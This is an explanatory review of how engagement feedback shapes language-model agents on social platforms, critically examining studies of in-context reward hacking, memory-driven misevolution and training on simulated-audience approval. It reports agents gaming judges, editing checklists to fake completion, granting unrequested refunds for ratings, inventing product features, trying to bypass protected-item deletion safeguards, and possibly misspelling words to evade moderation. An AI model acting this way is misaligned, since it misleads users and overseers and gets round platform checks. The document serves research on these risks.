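# Feedback and Incentives for Language-Model Agents on Social Platforms, and the Risk of Rewarding Engagement

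## What counts as feedback for an agent that posts

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly runs a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On each run, an agent on a social platform can read a feed, look up some record of its past, and then post, reply, vote or stay silent. Researchers run hundreds or thousands of these agents on simulated platforms, mostly to study online behaviour without experimenting on the public. Other agents post on live sites such as Moltbook, a social network for agents.

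Posts draw reactions such as likes, replies and downvotes, and a platform can also remove a post or close an account. A reaction that marks an action as better is a reward signal, and one that marks it as worse is a penalty signal. People often adjust to these signals. Whether an agent does depends on the software running it, which visitors to the site cannot see. What a language model writes depends on its weights, the numbers set by training, and on the text it is given. A reaction can therefore affect later posts only by changing the weights, changing the text, or affecting which agents remain active.

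### One posting cycle

In *From Who They Are to How They Act*, La Gatta, Orlando and colleagues (2026) ran 980 agents on a simulated platform with a typical feedback cycle. Each agent has fixed instructions that give it a persona interested in healthcare, technology, religion or music and describe its habits, such as mostly resharing or mostly keeping quiet. At every turn, the program assembles a prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. The prompt contains the reshares, likes, dislikes and comments that the agent's earlier posts received, a summary of the agent's recent actions, a feed of recommended posts by other agents, and the list of available actions. The model returns an action, a reason for it and any accompanying content, such as the text of a new post. The platform updates its counts before the next turn. Each simulation ran for 25 turns.

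A language model has no memory of its own between turns, so what an agent remembers of earlier feedback depends on the program that runs it. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (Shirani and Bayati, 2025), which simulates 20,000 social-media users in the days before an election, notes that models forget earlier interactions unless the program puts them back into the prompt. Its own program restores a short summary of the agent's last session, the posts it dealt with and how likely it last said it was to vote. The designer therefore decides what the agent remembers, and that decision can favour popular posts even without an explicit reward. In the simulation by La Gatta and colleagues, short-term memory drops less relevant items as time passes, while long-term memory keeps those that score highly on reshares, likes, dislikes and the tone of their comments,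 so a popular post can remain available to the agent after less popular ones have been dropped.

Simulators differ considerably in the feedback they give agents. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), each turn opens with a recap of the agent's own posts and comments, its most frequent partners and any replies since the last step, but not likes. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) describes a Reddit-like technology forum where an agent first checks and answers its mentions, then takes two actions, such as sharing a link and reading a thread. After the agent comments on a post, the simulator also prompts it to like or dislike the post. The prompt in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) contains the agent's profile, the number of its neighbours in the network and those neighbours' recent posts,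 but has no field for how the agent's own posts were received.

Even when agents see reactions to their posts, the rest of the prompt also affects what they do. When La Gatta and colleagues left out the description of habits, their agents wrote an original post in about 84 percent of turns and almost never reshared anything. With the description included, original posts fell to about 25 percent. Agents in both versions could see how their earlier posts had done. A change in what agents post is therefore weak evidence that feedback influenced them unless researchers also run the same agents without the feedback.

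### Three routes from a reaction to a later post

Copying a reaction into the prompt gives the agent in-context feedback. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the direct effect lasts only as long as the text remains in context. A record of twelve likes gives a model no reason to seek more unless its instructions set likes as a goal or its training has already inclined it to pursue them. Feedback can also reach the agent indirectly, when a human operator notices which posts did well and rewrites the agent's instructions accordingly. The agent may also see how other accounts' posts fared. Shirani and Bayati show their agents up to five posts at a time, each with one sample reply and the likes and replies it received from accounts the agent follows, so an agent can pick up what succeeds without having posted anything itself.

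Training feedback changes the model's weights. A developer collects posts and the reactions to them, then adjusts the model to make posts like the better-received ones more likely. Some experiments use the approval of a simulated audience, in which other language models play members of the public and judge the posts. This works even if the model being trained never sees a like count. The new tendency can carry over to later posts, including those on a site where nobody votes, and it lasts until someone trains the model again or restores the old weights.

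Reactions can also decide which agents remain. For example, a platform might host a hundred agents, half of them careful and half prone to exaggeration, and remove the ten lowest scorers each week. If exaggeration reliably scores higher, all the careful agents will be gone after five weeks and the average post will be much less accurate, even though no surviving agent has changed how it writes. This selection requires agents that differ in lasting ways. If all hundred were copies of one model with identical instructions, removing the unlucky ones would change the posts little.

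Elimination removes an agent from the platform, while post removal takes down one post and lets the agent continue. An agent learns nothing from a post's removal unless its next prompt mentions the removal or a developer counts it in training. The same is true of karma, the running score that some platforms calculate from the votes an account receives. Karma may appear in the agent's prompt, determine whether the agent stays, do both, or only be displayed on a profile page.

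A vote can steer an agent only if the agent reads it, someone trains on it, or it affects which agents stay on the platform. Human visitors to a live site see the scores and may assume that the agents see them too. Whether the platform sorts its feed by votes also needs checking, because a vote on one agent's post then changes what other agents read. They may imitate the post even if its author never learns that it did well, so the vote still acts as in-context feedback for the agents that read the post.

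### Engagement, intended behaviour and proxies

Engagement means an audience's measured reactions to a post: likes, upvotes, replies, shares, clicks, or a reader's choice of that post over a rival. Intended behaviour is what the designer or operator wants from the agent, such as accurate and civil posts, whether or not anyone measures it. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the intended behaviour, and engagement is the usual one.

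Platforms use likes and clicks as feedback for practical reasons. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, a review of how platforms choose content, some 42 million daily users of Twitter (now X) create about 400 million posts a day, and each reads only a few hundred. The platform wants to keep them entertained, but that aim is too broad to determine which post to show each person at a given moment. Predicted likes or clicks are specific enough to decide this. Reactions also arrive quickly and are easy to count, whereas judging a post's accuracy takes somebody who knows the subject.

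A like count can be a fair proxy for the goals of an agent's owner but a poor one for the platform's goals. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that in a true society of agents, each member pursues its own interests or its user's, and may comply with the platform's goals, ignore them or undermine them. An agent that advertises a product, for example, could get the attention its owner wanted while filling the site with posts the platform's managers would rather not have.

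A proxy does no harm as long as it rises and falls with the thing it replaces. But when some change to a post would raise its likes and lower its accuracy, any process that optimizes for likes will favor that change.

### When a penalty cancels the advantage

Suppose an agent can report a piece of news accurately, for an expected 100 likes, or exaggerate it, for an expected 115, where "expected" means the average over many such posts. Suppose also that the platform catches an exaggerated post with probability *p* and then deducts *c* points from the agent's score, each point being worth one like. The likes themselves stay. On average the exaggerated post is worth

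115 − *p* × *c*,

and the accurate post is still worth 100. Accuracy pays better only if *p* × *c* exceeds 15.

Whether a penalty deters exaggeration therefore depends on both its size and the chance of incurring it. *MemeEconomy* (2026) simulates agents that post memes for karma, on a platform that removes posts in the most harmful tier 30 percent of the time. At that rate, the deduction in the example would have to exceed 50 points. If the platform caught only one exaggerated post in twenty, the deduction would have to exceed 300 points, three times what an honest post earns.

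If the platform also penalises accurate posts by mistake, with probability *q*, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *c* > 15. With *p* at 30 percent and *q* at 10 percent, the deduction has to exceed 75, up from 50. The calculation changes if the penalty cancels a post's likes instead of adding a separate deduction. An exaggerated post that is removed before anyone can react earns nothing, so a removal rate above about 13 percent is enough on its own to bring the average below 100.

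This assumes the agent responds to expected value, but a language model has no such calculation built in. An agent that learns only from its prompt may not know *p*. If the platform catches one exaggerated post in twenty, an agent that has exaggerated twenty times has a 36 percent chance of never having been penalized. The size of the penalty can hardly matter to an agent that does not know it exists. Training on thousands of posts should reflect the average outcome more accurately. A model may also refuse to exaggerate however large the reward, or exaggerate even when it gains nothing. Only experiments can show which of these a given model does.

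### How good a proxy is engagement among people?

Evidence from human platforms gives reason to doubt that engagement reflects what an audience wants. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's ranking algorithm, which chose posts by predicting engagement. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each user: the first ten the algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The users then rated both sets, mixed in random order.

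The algorithm's picks expressed more anger than the chronological tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings of the chronological tweets varied). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the opposing political side, by 0.24 in each case. Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75. Users said they wanted the algorithm's picks very slightly more overall, by 0.06, but they wanted its political picks less than the chronological ones, by 0.18. Twitter's internal tests had found that the same ranking kept people on the site for longer. On this evidence, engagement gave some indication of what people wanted, but it was most clearly misleading on politics.

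Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by what that person had said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Stated preferences are also a proxy, and they have their own bias. The audit captured a single moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. It measured which existing tweets the algorithm picked, so it cannot show whether people had begun writing angrier tweets in response to the algorithm.

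Some kinds of engagement reflect users' values less well than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the personal values of 715 American users of X with the values expressed in their feeds. The posts available from followed accounts matched users' values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm amplified correlated with users' own at −0.15. Likes and reposts agreed with users' stated values, but replies hardly did, and among Democrats the correlation for replies was slightly negative, perhaps because people reply in order to argue. X's ranking formula gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The finding on replies rests on few cases, since the team had only 961 usable reactions from 149 people and replies are a small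 share of reactions. A replication found the amplified values weakly aligned with Republicans' own, so the overall mismatch may be mostly among Democrats. Still, a designer who rewards an agent for replies is probably rewarding something other than approval.

Likes seem to affect how soon people post again. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) analysed over a million posts by some 4,000 people and found that Instagram users posted again about 18 percent sooner when their recent rate of likes was high. When they lowered the number of likes in an experiment with 176 participants, the wait between posts grew by about 11 percent. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) fitted several models to the posting of 2,696 Twitter users, and the best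 model combined learning from likes with habit. Both studies cover the timing of posts, not their content. Penalties may not simply have the opposite effect of rewards. Lindström and colleagues cite earlier work in which people whose posts received negative evaluations went on to write worse ones.

*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) provides closer evidence on content. The study used a classifier to identify outrage in 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. A doubling of the likes and shares for a user's outrage predicted 2 to 3 percent more outrage from that user the next day. The effect is small and the evidence is correlational, but the effect could build up over months of posting.

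Two experiments with 120 people each showed that likes can teach people to post either outraged or neutral tweets, depending on which the audience rewards. Participants scrolled through a feed of twelve tweets, then chose thirty times between two prewritten tweets to post, aiming to collect likes. In one experiment, everyone got more likes for outraged tweets, and participants chose them more and more often. In the other, some participants got more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose those.

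The feed affected participants' choices before they received any likes. In the first experiment, participants who had scrolled through mostly outraged tweets made an outraged first choice at odds of about five to one, while those who had seen a neutral feed leaned towards a neutral one. Brady and colleagues call this norm learning and distinguish it from learning by reward. An agent also reads a feed, usually in the same prompt as its own scores. If its posts grow angrier, it may be responding to its likes or imitating the posts in its feed, and an experimenter can tell which only by changing either the likes or the feed while holding the other fixed.

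## Engagement scores shown to a model between posts

People in Brady's experiments learned from likes which tweets to post. A language model's tweets may also change if a program repeatedly returns them with a prompt to make them more popular. Alexander Pan, Erik Jones, Meena Jagadeesan and Jacob Steinhardt tested this in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). When OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, rewrote tweets to raise their engagement, the tweets also became more toxic. This is an example of in-context reward hacking, the paper's term for when a model, without being retrained, does better on its stated goal over successive steps but worse on something its instructions leave out.

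### The tweet loop

In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran the loop with the original topics and prompts. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as the 2024 experiment had, and added two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-405B. The model first writes a tweet on a set topic. The program then repeatedly puts the latest tweet into a new prompt and asks for a more engaging version. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 compares the tweets in pairs and picks the more engaging one. Its choices stand in for likes and replies, since the public never sees the tweets.

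Wan and colleagues describe a prompt that contains the previous tweet and an instruction to improve it. They mention no score, so the model may get no feedback on its progress. A competitive version of the loop does provide feedback. Four copies of one model each write a tweet, GPT-3.5 picks the most engaging, and all four copies receive the winning tweet as the starting point for the next round. This usually continues for ten rounds.

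The experiment measures toxicity with Perspective API, a Google service that scores text from 0 to 1. According to *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025), a score of 0.7 means that about seven in ten readers would find the text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion.

Wan and colleagues then check whether toxicity tends to rise within each run. They use Kendall's rank correlation, which is the number of pairs of tweets in which the later one is more toxic, minus the number in which it is less toxic, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.15 give five rising pairs and one falling pair, so the correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. They count a run as rising if its correlation is above zero. If rewriting had no effect on toxicity, about half of all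 runs would rise by chance.

The table gives the percentage of runs in which toxicity rose, first for the plain loop and then for three attempts to prevent the rise.

| Model | Plain loop | Self-check | Safety-first prompt | LCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55 | 59 | 42 | 46 |
| GPT-4 | 76 | 74 | 70 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69 | 60 | 35 | 43 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85 | 58 | 70 | 53 |

In the plain loop, the average correlation was significantly above zero for all four models. GPT-3.5 had the weakest result, with only slightly more than half of its runs trending upward, though the upward trends were more consistent than the downward ones. Llama had the highest percentage of upward runs, but its test statistics are consistent with a sample of only 20 runs.

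These figures measure the direction of the change but not its size. A run whose score rises from 0.02 to 0.05 counts the same as one whose score rises from 0.1 to 0.8, though only the second would concern a moderator. *Whispering Experts* (2024) cites studies finding that Perspective API raises many false alarms and reacts strongly to swear words and to words naming social groups. A rewrite that adds a mild expletive for emphasis could therefore raise the score without becoming hostile to anyone.

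### What more careful instructions achieve

Wan and colleagues tried adding the missing requirement to the prompt in a general form, telling the model always to place safety above the task. This eliminated the upward trend in toxicity for GPT-3.5 and Qwen but hardly changed GPT-4's behavior. Llama improved, but its toxicity still rose in 70 percent of runs. Asking the model to check each tweet for harmful content and rewrite it if necessary also did almost nothing for GPT-4, possibly because the model checks one tweet at a time, and a tweet can be slightly harsher than the last without being harmful enough to fail.

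More specific instructions worked better. LCO, the method Wan and colleagues propose, first prompts the model to list what could go wrong in tweets on the topic, then adds that list to the task. With this step alone, the share of GPT-4 runs with rising toxicity fell from 76 to 42 percent. The step may have reduced engagement somewhat, since GPT-3.5's engagement did not climb steadily under the same treatment. The full method then generates several candidate tweets, blends or rewrites them, and uses another model to choose among them. Its results are inflated because Perspective API both helps rank the candidates and measures the outcome.

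*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a different side effect. Its system has one control that makes headlines more engaging and another that suppresses clickbait. With both on, headlines became more engaging by the study's measures and stayed faithful to the article. The paper concludes that clickbait appears when nothing in the process discourages it. This is encouraging for designers who know which side effect to expect, but the study leaves testing with human judges and real engagement data to future work.

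### Whether the audience's verdict matters

At least three things in the loop could make tweets more toxic: the instruction to be engaging, the presence of the earlier tweet, and the audience's judgment, when the model receives it. Only the audience's judgment is feedback of the kind that likes provide on a platform.

Earlier text in a prompt can strongly affect what a model writes, even without any reward. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), models received 30 past tweets by a real user and wrote replies as that user. The larger models often wrote replies more toxic than the sample tweets, though no one had asked them to be popular. If a model tends to exaggerate the tone of its prompt, feeding its own tweets back to it will make its new tweets steadily more extreme.

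Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, separated the effect of seeing earlier attempts from the effect of seeing their scores. They gave models coding problems and text-based science tasks, and performance improved when they showed the models their previous attempts with the score each had earned. It improved by nearly as much when they reversed the scores so that the best attempts had the worst scores, replaced the scores with random numbers, or deleted them.

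In a further test with six models, Kwon and colleagues kept the earlier attempts the same and varied only the scores. Showing the models earlier attempts with their true scores helped in 147 of 360 combinations of model and problem, but random or reversed scores did at least as well in 133 of those. The models seemed mostly to be copying the earlier attempts. When one model was shown ten earlier programs without scores, the share of its answers matching one of the ten rose from 16 to 34 percent. If anything, it was more likely to repeat the worst program than the best.

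Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from similar behaviour in *Reward Is Enough*. Their models also saw all their earlier answers with numerical scores and improved as the record grew. The researchers take this as evidence that a model can pursue a score without training, but given Kwon and colleagues' result, improvement alone is weak evidence for that. Neither study used social posts, where "more engaging" is a vaguer goal than passing a test and a model might rely more on whatever evaluation it gets.

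The competitive tweet loop weakly suggests that verdicts were not driving the drift. Its agents learned which tweet had won, so if verdicts were the cause, toxicity should have risen more often than in the plain loop. It rose slightly less often: in 69 percent of runs for GPT-4, compared with 76 percent in the plain loop, and in 50 percent for GPT-3.5, which is no trend. The two loops differ in other ways and the samples are small, so this does not rule out an effect. A proper test would add a loop that asks for a rewrite without mentioning engagement, and another that names the losing tweet as the winner. If toxicity rose equally in all of them, popularity would explain little of the increase.

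Competition can also change the tweets without any model responding to popularity. If the judge picks the sharpest tweet in each round and every agent starts the next round from it, the tweets can get sharper over time. A feed sorted by votes could have the same effect.

### A model in place of the public

The engagement scores in the loop come from GPT-3.5, and people might react differently. Wan and colleagues compared their judge of safe actions with human answers, but not their judge of engaging tweets. Using human judges instead would not necessarily help, since *The Influence of Text Variation on User Engagement in Cross-Platform Content Sharing* (2025) cites research in which people barely beat chance at picking the more popular of two posts. In *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025), GPT-4.1 predicted the popularity of comments with 81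 percent accuracy when told which video they were about. That is a newer model on a narrow topic, so the result lends little support to GPT-3.5 as a judge of tweets in general. Real users' reactions to the tweets would show whether its scores are accurate.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Jane Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one copy of a model score and criticise college application essays while another copy revised them, for five rounds. Three human readers with a background in the humanities also graded each essay, using the same rubric. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the model's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only area in which both sets of scores improved steadily.

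The judge's scores differed clearly from the human scores only when the judge and the writer saw the same number of earlier rounds. A judge that read each essay on its own gave scores close to the human ones. This makes the tweet experiment's results somewhat more credible, because a separate model compares the finished tweets. However, when GPT-3.5 judges its own tweets, it may still miss the same flaws it missed when writing them.

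"Reward hacking" also has a different meaning in the essay experiment, where the judge's score stopped tracking the quality it was supposed to measure. A better judge would fix that. In the tweet loop, the problem would remain even if the engagement score were perfectly accurate, because the most engaging tweet may be a nasty one. Toxicity is also only one of the problems a tweet can have. A friendly rewrite that invents a statistic would score well on engagement and still get a low toxicity score from Perspective API.

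### Refining an output and refining a policy

When a model rewrites a tweet in response to what came before, it is doing output refinement. The 2024 paper distinguishes this from policy refinement, in which an agent changes its course of action after seeing the results of earlier steps. In the paper's example of policy refinement, a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to finish its task.

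Wan and colleagues give a full record of a similar case. A user asks an agent to delete every item on a to-do list with "Test" in its title. One deletion fails because other workflows depend on the item, and another fails because the item is protected. The agent then tries to change the protected item's status so that it can delete it, but the system refuses that too. The user's request didn't call for getting around a safeguard. The agent came up with the idea after it tried to delete the item directly and got an error message.

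Across a set of such tasks in a simulated environment, GPT-4, acting as judge, found this kind of unsafe behaviour in 22 to 33 percent of runs, depending on the model. GPT-3.5 behaved unsafely in 10 percent of runs without simulated errors and in 32 percent when a run could contain up to two errors, but GPT-4 showed no such rise. With up to three errors, GPT-3.5's rate dropped to 8 percent, perhaps because the agent gave up.

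A notice that a social platform has removed a post is also an error message. An agent firmly instructed to spread a message might respond by softening the post or by misspelling the words that triggered the removal. The tweet loop cannot show which the agent would do, because it contains no penalties and the agent can only rewrite.

### Newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and the models Wan and colleagues added date from 2024. Evidence on later models comes mostly from other tasks. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and Martinez, 2024) found that by repeatedly reflecting on their own attempts, GPT-4o and OpenAI's early reasoning models could learn to cheat on a task, for example by editing a checklist to make unfinished research look complete. *COBALT* (2026) reports that even recent models hack their feedback in coding, where a faulty test can lead them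 to abandon a correct program.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing an agent that reads its own ratings. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a memory of past actions and the feedback they had earned, followed by a new request. The seven models tested included GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In more than 60 percent of cases, leading models repeated actions that had earned good feedback at the expense of the user or the business, such as offering a refund nobody had asked for. None of them did this without the memory. Telling the agents to treat memories as reference only and decide for themselves reduced the average rate of this behavior from 72 to 51 percent.

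Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves, so the rate on a live site could be much lower. Removing the memory removes both the past actions and their ratings, so it is unclear whether the agents were pursuing approval or copying those actions. In *MemeEconomy*, by contrast, simply instructing agents to maximise karma did not increase harmful choices.

Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a flawed instruction saved to memory affects every later answer, whereas a flaw that arises while a model refines one answer may affect only that answer. In one case Wahi describes, an edited prompt raised a model judge's approval of a system's explanations from 23 to 80 percent by adopting vocabulary the judge tended to approve, but the system was no more precise at finding defects than before.

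Larger or more capable models are not reliably safer. In the tweet loop, GPT-4 drifted more often than GPT-3.5, but in the essay experiment its scores stayed closer to the human ones. *Honesty to Subterfuge* found that more capable models cheated sooner and more often. Among the models that Shao and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst and GPT-5 did best, though both were leading models of their time.

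McKee-Reid and colleagues advise caution about safety tests that give a model only one attempt, because a model that behaves well at first may find a shortcut after several rounds of feedback. Even a long test can stop too early. In a simulation by Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. By round 60, it was offering refunds far too freely.

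## Models trained on the approval of a simulated audience

The tweet loop left the model's weights unchanged. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead trained two models to write social-media posts that simulated readers preferred, using the readers' choices as feedback. They then checked whether the posts had become less accurate or more dangerous. Their abstract reports "a 7.5% engagement boost" on social media alongside "188.6% more disinformation", but both numbers come from only one of the two models and are easy to misread.

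"Moloch" is a nickname for a race to the bottom, in which each competitor gains from a choice that leaves everyone worse off. *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, traces this use to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*.

### Two posts and twenty readers

For the social-media task, El and Zou used real news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, 1,024 for training and another 1,024 for testing. The model receives an article and an instruction to write a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts". It writes out its reasoning, which readers never see, and then the post. During training, it does this twice per article, so each post competes with another by the same model. No rival adapts to what the model has learned, so the experiment can show only a first step towards a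 race to the bottom.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays all the readers, using 20 personas that El and Zou took from an existing dataset of character profiles. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the personas are characters from popular films and considers the small panel a significant limitation. One persona is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who lives in Kansas and loves playing with her dog. Each persona sees the two posts as if scrolling through a feed, comments on them and picks the one it would like, and the post with more votes wins.

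The prompt for this choice contains the posts but not the article, so if one post reports 78 deaths and the other 80, the readers cannot tell which is right.

El and Zou trained two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each has about eight billion weights, which is small by current standards. For comparison, they also trained the models to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions and campaign statements from candidates' biographies. The personas then chose which product to buy or which candidate to vote for.

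### What the training rewards

El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning discards the losing post and trains the model to reproduce the winning one, along with the reasoning that led to it. For each article, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

−log *P*(winning post and its reasoning | article),

where *P* is the probability that the model would write exactly that text after reading the article. The higher the probability, the lower the loss. Training reduces the average loss over all the articles.

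A post that wins narrowly counts as much in this formula as one that wins unanimously. The formula does not include accuracy, so the model also learns any errors in the winning post.

Text feedback, which El and Zou introduce as a less explored alternative, also uses the readers' comments. The model learns to predict what each of the 20 personas wrote about the two posts, and the loss becomes

−log *P*(winning post and its reasoning | article) − λ × [log *P*(comment 1 | article, both posts) + … + log *P*(comment 20 | article, both posts)].

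El and Zou set λ, the weight given to the comments, to 1. A vote shows only which post won, but a reader might explain in a comment that they liked the vivid opening and found the ending preachy. El and Zou expected a model that can predict such comments to write better posts, even though nobody asks it for comments after training.

Text feedback usually won over the audience more than rejection fine-tuning did, but this may be because the model picked up GPT-4o-mini's style. Twenty of the 21 terms in the formula concern comments written by GPT-4o-mini, which may favor posts that resemble its own writing. El and Zou raise this possibility, and one of their extra experiments is consistent with it. When they trained GPT-4o-mini itself, which had no new style to learn from the comments, text feedback did worse on social-media posts than rejection fine-tuning. They caution that this needs more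 testing.

### How much the posts changed

After training, El and Zou had the audience choose between posts that the trained and untrained versions of each model wrote from new articles. The audience preferred the posts by Qwen trained with text feedback 57.5 percent of the time, and those by Llama trained the same way 52.4 percent of the time. The "7.5% engagement boost" is the difference between Qwen's win rate and the 50 percent expected from a tie, not a 7.5 percent increase in likes. Because every reader had to choose one of the two posts, the result does not measure how many would have liked either one in an ordinary feed.

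El and Zou then tested for harm with misalignment probes, in which GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, flagged posts that contained a given kind of harm. The disinformation probe checked for numbers or other quantitative claims that were missing from the prompt, which contains the article. The unsafe encouragement probe checked whether the post encouraged or glamorised dangerous or illegal acts.

The table gives the percentage of posts that GPT-4o flagged. "Biographies" refers to the film characters. "Demographics" refers to readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. El and Zou repeated the whole experiment with this second audience.

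| Harm | Audience | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Biographies | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Disinformation | Biographies | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Disinformation | Demographics | Qwen | 2.70 | 2.38 | 4.79 |
| Disinformation | Demographics | Llama | 5.86 | 4.39 | 5.66 |
| Unsafe encouragement | Biographies | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
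| Unsafe encouragement | Biographies | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Unsafe encouragement | Demographics | Qwen | 1.73 | 1.50 | 1.66 |
| Unsafe encouragement | Demographics | Llama | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.33 |

The 188.6 percent rise in disinformation was an increase from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of Qwen's posts, or from about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024. Random variation in what the model wrote is unlikely to explain the whole increase. But about 95 percent of the trained model's posts still contained no unsupported figures. Llama's disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent, even though the audience liked its posts slightly more than before.

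Averaging the two models' percentage changes gives a rise of about 80 percent because Qwen started from a very low rate, but the average of their actual rates rose from 4.7 to 5.2 percent of posts. The abstract's other social-media result, a 16.3 percent increase in the promotion of harmful behaviour, amounts to about three more posts by Qwen (19 instead of 16), which could easily be chance.

El and Zou illustrate the change in content with an article about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, that killed at least 78 people. The untrained model's post mentioned a deadly explosion and many injuries but gave no numbers. After rejection fine-tuning, the post correctly reported at least 78 dead and 180 injured. After text feedback, it described "another brutal bombing" that killed 80 and injured 180.

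The count of 80 looks like a rounded version of 78, with "at least" left out. The post from rejection fine-tuning is as accurate as the original and more informative. Perhaps the audience favoured posts with specific details, which gave the model more chances to get a detail wrong. A model that consistently gets one figure in twenty wrong will publish more errors if it cites more figures. Counting errors per figure cited would show whether this happened.

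### Sales and elections

The abstract pairs gains in sales and votes with increases in harmful behavior that come from different models or training methods. The 6.3-point gain in sales comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, but the 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama with text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, deceptive pitches rose by only 5.7 percent, from 2.28 to 2.41 percent of all pitches. The 4.9-point gain in votes comes from Llama, but the increases in disinformation and populist rhetoric quoted with it come from Qwen. The version of Llama that gained those votes had a larger rise in disinformation than the one quoted, at 26.2 percent, but a smaller rise in populism, so this pairing does not consistently exaggerate the harm.

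Populist language gives the clearest evidence that the audience's approval changed how the models wrote. Its use rose for both models, with both training methods and both audiences. The probe flagged it in about a quarter of the untrained models' statements, so this comparison rests on far more cases than the social-media ones. In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution. After training, the model described the candidate as standing up to "the radical progressive left's assault" on the Constitution. El and Zou accept that populism can express genuine public feeling, but they count it as misalignment when a model adopts it merely because it wins approval.

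The prompts for all three tasks told the models to stay true to their source. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found such instructions weak even without any training. Under competitive pressure, its agents made up product features in 63 to 80 percent of the listings they wrote for a simulated marketplace, despite an instruction to be honest. These rates are much higher than El and Zou's, perhaps because the agents saw their rivals' listings and knew only some of their own product's features. They invented far less once customer complaints lowered their reputation and sales, provided a reminder then prompted them to reconsider their behavior.

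When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, another safeguard blocked the election task, but the service accepted the other two.

### Chance, false alarms and a missing comparison

El and Zou used the second audience to test whether the results depended on the film characters. Win rates, populism in campaign statements and misrepresentation in sales pitches all rose about as much as before. On social media, disinformation rose by 9.2 percent but unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7 percent, averaged over both models and both training methods. El and Zou suggest that these harms may appeal to people through their worldview and life experience, which the biographies describe but the demographic profiles leave out.

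Chance may explain much of the difference. An untrained model has no information about its readers, so its disinformation rate should have been about the same in both experiments. Yet untrained Qwen's rate was 1.66 percent in one and 2.70 percent in the other, and Llama's was 7.78 and 5.86 percent. Llama's fall after training with the biographies is barely larger than the gap between its two untrained rates. Qwen trained with text feedback ended at 4.79 percent with both audiences, so its rise was 189 percent in one experiment and 77 percent in the other only because the starting rates differed.

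El and Zou report small margins of error for most of these figures, but the margins come from three runs of the GPT-4o probe. They measure how consistently GPT-4o judges posts, not how much the results might change if someone trained the models again.

To check the five probes, El and Zou labelled 100 texts by hand, 20 for each probe. The disinformation probe for social media matched their labels on 18 of 20. The unsafe-encouragement probe missed four of the ten posts they considered harmful, so the real rates may be higher than those in the table.

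Half of the texts in this check were harmful, whereas GPT-4o flagged only about one in sixty of untrained Qwen's posts for disinformation. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged just 1 percent of harmless posts, about ten of the 17 flags would be false alarms. A check of 20 posts is too small to detect that error rate, but reading all 17 flagged posts, and the 49 from the trained model, would show how many contained disinformation.

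The disinformation question is also narrow. It would miss a post that invents a quotation or falsely accuses someone of a crime without introducing a number. It would also count a correct population figure as disinformation if the article omitted it.

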